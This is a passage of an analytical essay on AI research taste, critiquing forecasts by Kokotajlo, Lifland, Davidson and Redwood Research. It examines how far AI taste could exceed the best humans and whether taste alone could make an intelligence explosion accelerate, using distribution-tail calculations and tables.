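Kokotajlo and Lifland think that AIs at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments. They see no reason why humans should be near the limit, and no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range, where the gaps between researchers are still large. They say the best researcher at a leading lab has about 3 times the taste of the median one there, who probably has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. They add that the average person could hardly do the work at all.

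To guess how far this continues, they borrow Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. They apply a version they call "hand-wavy" to taste, by which the best taste any human could have may be as far above today's best as today's best is above their ordinary peers. They suggest that a thousand Earths, or a million, would contain someone with taste about 10 times better than anyone's today, who would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. This person would roughly match a SIAR.

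They expect the ceiling for machines to be higher still, because an AI can differ from a human brain in size, architecture and learning algorithm. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles out. Their scenario nevertheless has the progress multiplier reaching 1,000,000 by 2035, though they put little effort into that number because the story would be much the same with a plateau at 1,000. The 1,000,000 figure is also partly an average that includes discoveries unaided humans would never make, for which the multiplier is infinite.

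The forum comment *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that researchers at the 90th percentile have almost the same brain size, genes and experience as the very best, yet the very best seem to have maybe ten times the taste. It concludes that a population trillions of times larger would include people with ordinary-looking brains and at least ten times the taste of today's best, and that minds that differ more from ours should do better still.

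This argument works only if the tenfold gap is a gap in taste, but luck, chips and reputation can also make similar people's records differ tenfold. Two brains of the same size may also have learned very different things, so the causes of the gap may not be as small as they look. Someone who replied to the comment agreed with its direction but drew a more modest conclusion: in his model, a tenfold improvement in algorithms might be worth about 20 times as much research labour instead of 10 times. He also pointed out that AIs could develop better taste by training to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any person could practise on, and that this method doesn't depend on the human spread.

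Some of the headroom may already be visible, since the best model in Sherburn's *TasteVal* scored above the expert baseline, though not necessarily above the best human.

### What a thousand Earths would add

The claim about a thousand Earths is specific enough to check against the AI Futures Model's distribution, in which one researcher in a thousand has at least 3.7 times the median taste. Each standard deviation in this distribution adds 0.423 to the natural logarithm of taste.

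If the best AI researcher alive is one in 10,000, she is 3.72 standard deviations above the median, and her taste is e^(3.72 × 0.423), or 4.8 times the median. A thousand Earths would have ten million AI researchers, and the best of them would be 5.20 standard deviations above the median, with taste 9.0 times the median. That is 9.0 / 4.8, or about 1.9, times the taste of today's best.

| Population | How rare its best researcher is | Standard deviations above the median | Taste (median = 1) | Gain over today's best |
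|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's field | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4.8 | 1 |
| A thousand Earths | 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| A million Earths | 1 in 10 billion | 6.36 | 15 | 3.1 |
| A trillion Earths | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 8.22 | 32 | 6.7 |

Multiplying the population by a thousand adds 1.5 standard deviations, and doing it again adds only 1.2, because the bell curve thins out faster further above the mean. A tenfold gain would require the population of about four quadrillion Earths.

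A power law behaves differently, since multiplying the population by a fixed number always multiplies the best person's taste by a fixed number. If the share of people above a level falls as that level to the power a, a thousand Earths multiply the best taste by 1,000^(1/a). For this to equal 10, a must be 3, which means that each doubling of taste cuts the number of people above it by a factor of eight. (This exponent counts everyone above a level. Lotka's exponent of 2 counts authors with exactly n papers, and corresponds to 1 here.)

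If a power law with an exponent of 3 held from the median upward, the 99.9th percentile would be 500^(1/3) ≈ 7.9 times the median, about twice the model's 3.7. Matching the model's figure requires an exponent of 4.75, which gives a gain of 4.3 from a thousand Earths.

The 3.7 may be the wrong starting point because it describes people a lab has already selected. A thousand Earths would multiply the whole field, where researchers vary more. If the median researcher at a top lab is 3 to 10 times as good as the median worldwide, and the best researcher is about 3 times as good as the lab's median, then the best has 10 to 30 times the taste of the field's median. The table shows what each assumption implies if the best researcher is one in 10,000.

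| Shape of the distribution | Gain from a thousand Earths | Gain from a million Earths |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, 99.9th percentile at 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Lognormal, today's best at 10 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Lognormal, today's best at 30 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Power law, 99.9th percentile at 3.7 | 4.3 | 18 |
| Power law with an exponent of 3 | 10 | 100 |

So Kokotajlo and Lifland could be right about a million Earths even with a lognormal distribution, if taste varies across the field as much as they think. They are probably wrong about a thousand Earths, because with a lognormal, a tenfold gain from that many would require one researcher in a thousand to have about 120 times the median taste.

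Their appeal to Lindy's law doesn't help settle the shape of the tail, because it assumes the heavy tail that the argument depends on. Under Lindy's law, a quantity's expected remainder grows in proportion to what has already passed, which implies a power law. Distributions whose tails thin out faster than a power law's mostly fit the counts of papers and citations better.

Biology might also limit how far human ability can extend. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a blog post from an AI safety organisation, puts the limit of human variation at around 7 to 9 standard deviations above the median. Under the 3.7 lognormal, the person ten times better than today's best, expected once in four quadrillion Earths, would be 9.2 standard deviations above it, so perhaps no number of Earths would produce one. This limit wouldn't apply to machines, but a modeller who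 makes that argument can no longer cite possible humans as evidence of what is achievable.

### Nine standard deviations above the median

The AI Futures Model measures AIs in standard deviations, which the AI Futures Project also defines with parallel Earths. An AI's level is its percentile among an unlimited number of imagined researchers, drawn from whatever process produced the lab's human staff, converted to standard deviations on the bell curve. If the top human is one in a thousand, at 3.09 standard deviations, a SIAR's lead over that person is twice that, which puts the SIAR at 9.27, a level that about one person in 10²⁰ would reach. That is far rarer than the best of a million Earths, so the SIAR in the newer model is much more extreme than the one in the older argument.

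In the model, an AI 9 standard deviations above the median human has 3.7³, or about 51, times the median taste and 14 times the best human's. This assumes that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor of about 1.5. Thomas Kwa doubted this after talking with the modellers. Using their method, he calculated that someone 9 standard deviations above the median should have about 50 times better research ideas, but said he had no idea whether that was true.

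Lifland answered that the model limits taste, so taste grows more slowly in practice than the constant factor implies, and that a constant factor fitted the 12 survey answers fairly well within the human range. But the survey stops at the top researcher, about 3 standard deviations up, and has no data on the next 6. Consider three cases that are identical up to the best human and differ only over those 6. If the factor stays constant, the AI has about 13 times the taste of the best human. If each standard deviation adds 20% less to the logarithm of taste than the one before, it has 3.5 times, and if each adds 20% more, it has about 150 times.

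Using a power law instead would make an even bigger difference. Under the power law that matches the 3.7, someone 9 standard deviations above the median has over 8,000 times the median taste.

A Redwood Research post considers a similar choice. In one model, each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up the ranking of human professionals by a fixed factor, for example from 1,000th best to 50th best, or from the very best to the best of 20 Earths. In the other, it adds a fixed number of standard deviations, which moves the AI up the ranking by a larger factor each time. The post prefers ranks around the level of top humans and standard deviations above it, because progress by a fixed factor in rank would have been too slow to match what happened in Go. The best Go program one could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

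Go is good evidence that ability can far exceed the human range. It is weaker evidence that the returns to ability continue, since a program that already beats every human can't win more games against them by improving. Research may have a similar ceiling. In the earlier pool of ten experiments, where random choice averages 1.9 units and the best experiment yields 10, no judge can have a taste multiplier above 5.3, however many standard deviations above the median. Real research offers far more choices, but nobody knows how much better the best available experiment is than the one a top researcher would pick.

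Redwood Research argues in a post that the best AI researchers seem much better than the median, so one should naively expect returns to continue past the best human. But it also considers it plausible that diminishing returns "bite hard only a bit beyond the human range".

### Davidson's route through effective compute

Tom Davidson handles the same problem by converting smarter AIs into an equivalent number of extra researchers, rather than giving taste its own term. In his illustrative example, one standard deviation of ability is equivalent to having three times as many researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times faster. He then assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect, so six would be equivalent to 729 times as many researchers and would make progress about 11 times faster.

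Davidson's method assumes that enough average researchers could replace a genius and that hundreds of times more of them wouldn't get in each other's way. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but Davidson says they roughly cancel out as long as gains in quality keep helping at the same rate. His method therefore depends on constant returns per standard deviation just as much as the AI Futures Model does. The AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste.

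His median parameters imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers' progress 4 times faster. He then checked this against the human spread. He took the 6.25 from the AI 2027 survey and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how much effective compute separates a worse human expert from a better one. This gave only 2.2 times per tenfold increase. (He had first used 2.5, the figure for upgrading a real lab, and got 1.5, until a reader pointed out that the 6.25 was the right one.)

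At a gain of 2.2 per tenfold increase, going from the median researcher to the best takes about 2.3 tenfold increases, since 2.2^2.3 is about 6.25. Over the same 2.3 tenfold increases, the model's 3.7 for taste alone gives a gain of about 1.8 per tenfold increase. A gain of 4 would require the best researchers to be about 25 times better than the median.

Davidson concluded that he may have given too much weight to smarter AIs, but he also distrusted the 2.2. Combined with his other assumptions, it implies that a lab would do better to run twice as many copies of its current AI than to double the effective compute used to train a smarter one, which seemed wrong to him. The difference is small in his example. If tripling the researchers gives 1.5 times the progress, doubling them gives about 1.29 times, while at 2.2 per tenfold increase, doubling effective compute gives about 1.27 times. Greenblatt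 also assumed that some of the compute would go into running more and faster copies, so putting all of it into quality would bring the 2.2 closer to the 4.

Davidson also discussed why returns might increase beyond the human range. When a new AI is the most intelligent being yet, it finds many ideas that are easy for it but were nearly impossible for everyone before it. A weaker version of this effect should appear among people, with gains growing toward the very best person. He guessed that if the survey had compared the 10th-best researcher with the best, the answers might have been similar to those comparing the median researcher with the best.

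This can't be literally true inside one lab, because the 10th-best researcher would then be no better than the median one, but a weaker version could be. If skill is lognormal and the best of a thousand researchers is 6.25 times as good as the median, she should be about 1.6 times as good as the 10th best. A larger gap would suggest rising returns. In the 12 survey answers on taste, the gains per standard deviation were about the same near the top as lower down, which is slight evidence against rising returns. But the human data could miss the effect, because a top researcher has rivals who are almost as good and a new AI may not. The effect might also be short-lived, because many copies of the same AI would soon use up the ideas that had just come within reach.

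### When better taste speeds itself up

An AI with better taste improves AI software faster, and better software produces AIs with better taste. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for the case where, once AIs do all the research, better taste makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last, without extra chips or better coding.

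The condition follows from two rates. One is m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. The other is β, which measures how much harder ideas are to find as software improves. With chips and coding fixed,

growth rate of software efficiency ∝ (software efficiency)^(m − β)

so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The forecasters' median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. When software efficiency doubles, taste therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.248, or 1.19, while the next improvement takes 2^0.315, or 1.24, times as much research effort. Each doubling of software efficiency thus takes about 5% longer than the last. Taste needs about four such doublings to double once, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. In formula form, the ratio is 2^(β/m − 1).

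In the median case, better taste alone doesn't lead to acceleration. But it does in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the previous one, which is roughly the pace implied by AI 2027's median parameters.

The human ratio enters through m, which is the product of two numbers:

m = standard deviations of taste gained per doubling of effective compute × doublings of taste per standard deviation

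The second comes from the human spread. A ratio of 3.7 is 1.89 doublings, and dividing by 3.09 standard deviations gives 0.61 doublings per standard deviation. The first, which reflects how quickly AIs passed through the human range at other skills, must then be about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 per tenfold increase.

With everything else at its median, the human ratio would have to be about 5.3 for taste alone to sustain its own acceleration. The table also shows how long taste would take to grow tenfold if software efficiency initially doubled every month.

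| Taste at the 99.9th percentile (median = 1) | Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the one before | Time for taste to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 years |
| 3.7 | 1.2 | 19 months |
| 5.3 | 1.0 | 11 months |
| 7.5 | 0.89 | 7 months |
| 17 | 0.75 | 4 months |

The ratio of 2.7 comes from physicists' citations, assuming taste explains half of the variance in Q. The 7.5 is the spread of Q in theoretical computer science, assuming taste explains all of it. The 17 comes from Norwegian academics' publications and includes differences in how much they publish, so it is almost certainly too high for taste. The estimates from citations alone fall on both sides of the threshold. The ratio would have to be about 31 to match AI 2027's factor of 0.7.

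An error in how fast AIs gain taste matters just as much. With a ratio of 3.7, progress accelerates if AIs gain more than about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. Redwood Research estimates a gain of 1.2, with what it calls huge error bars, in addition to the AIs running somewhat faster and in three times as many copies. At that rate, each doubling of taste takes about a third longer than the last.

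That estimate starts from exam scores. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and between 1 and 1.4 on the two main parts of the GRE, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics. Other comparisons give higher figures. The training curve of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations, and the correlation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6. At 2 standard deviations, each doubling of taste would take about 10% less time than the last. None of these figures measures research taste, and exam scores may improve faster than taste because AI companies can train on similar questions.

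The two factors can also offset each other. A ratio of 2.5 with a gain of 2 standard deviations gives almost the same m as the median values do.

However, they have to refer to the same group of people, and in the sources they may not. Exam results are in standard deviations of everyone who sat the exam, while the 3.7 describes researchers a lab has already selected. In the earlier example of a lab that hires exactly the top 1% of its field, the median and the 99.9th percentile inside the lab are only 1.69 standard deviations of the whole field apart, not 3.09. If AIs gain 1.35 of the field's standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, they cross that gap almost twice as fast as the model assumes. Each doubling of taste then takes about 20% less time than the last instead of 20% more. Redwood Research mentions the mixing of populations as a weakness of its own estimate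 but doubts that it matters much compared with the other errors, although in this calculation it is enough to change whether the doublings speed up or slow down.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a comparable quantity without using the human ratio. It measures how many times AI research labour doubles each time the total research so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1. Their median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think progress is about 60% likely to accelerate, at least at first. The AI Futures Model's median values correspond to about 0.8, but that number includes only taste, while Davidson and Houlden also include the gains from running more copies.

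In the AI Futures Model, takeoff can be fast even if taste alone doesn't accelerate, because growing compute and some continued gains from coding also contribute. In half of the model's simulations, AI gets from fully automated coding to superintelligence within about five years. Lifland, who also allows for factors the model leaves out, such as AIs improving chip production, forecasts a 60% chance that this takes less than three years.
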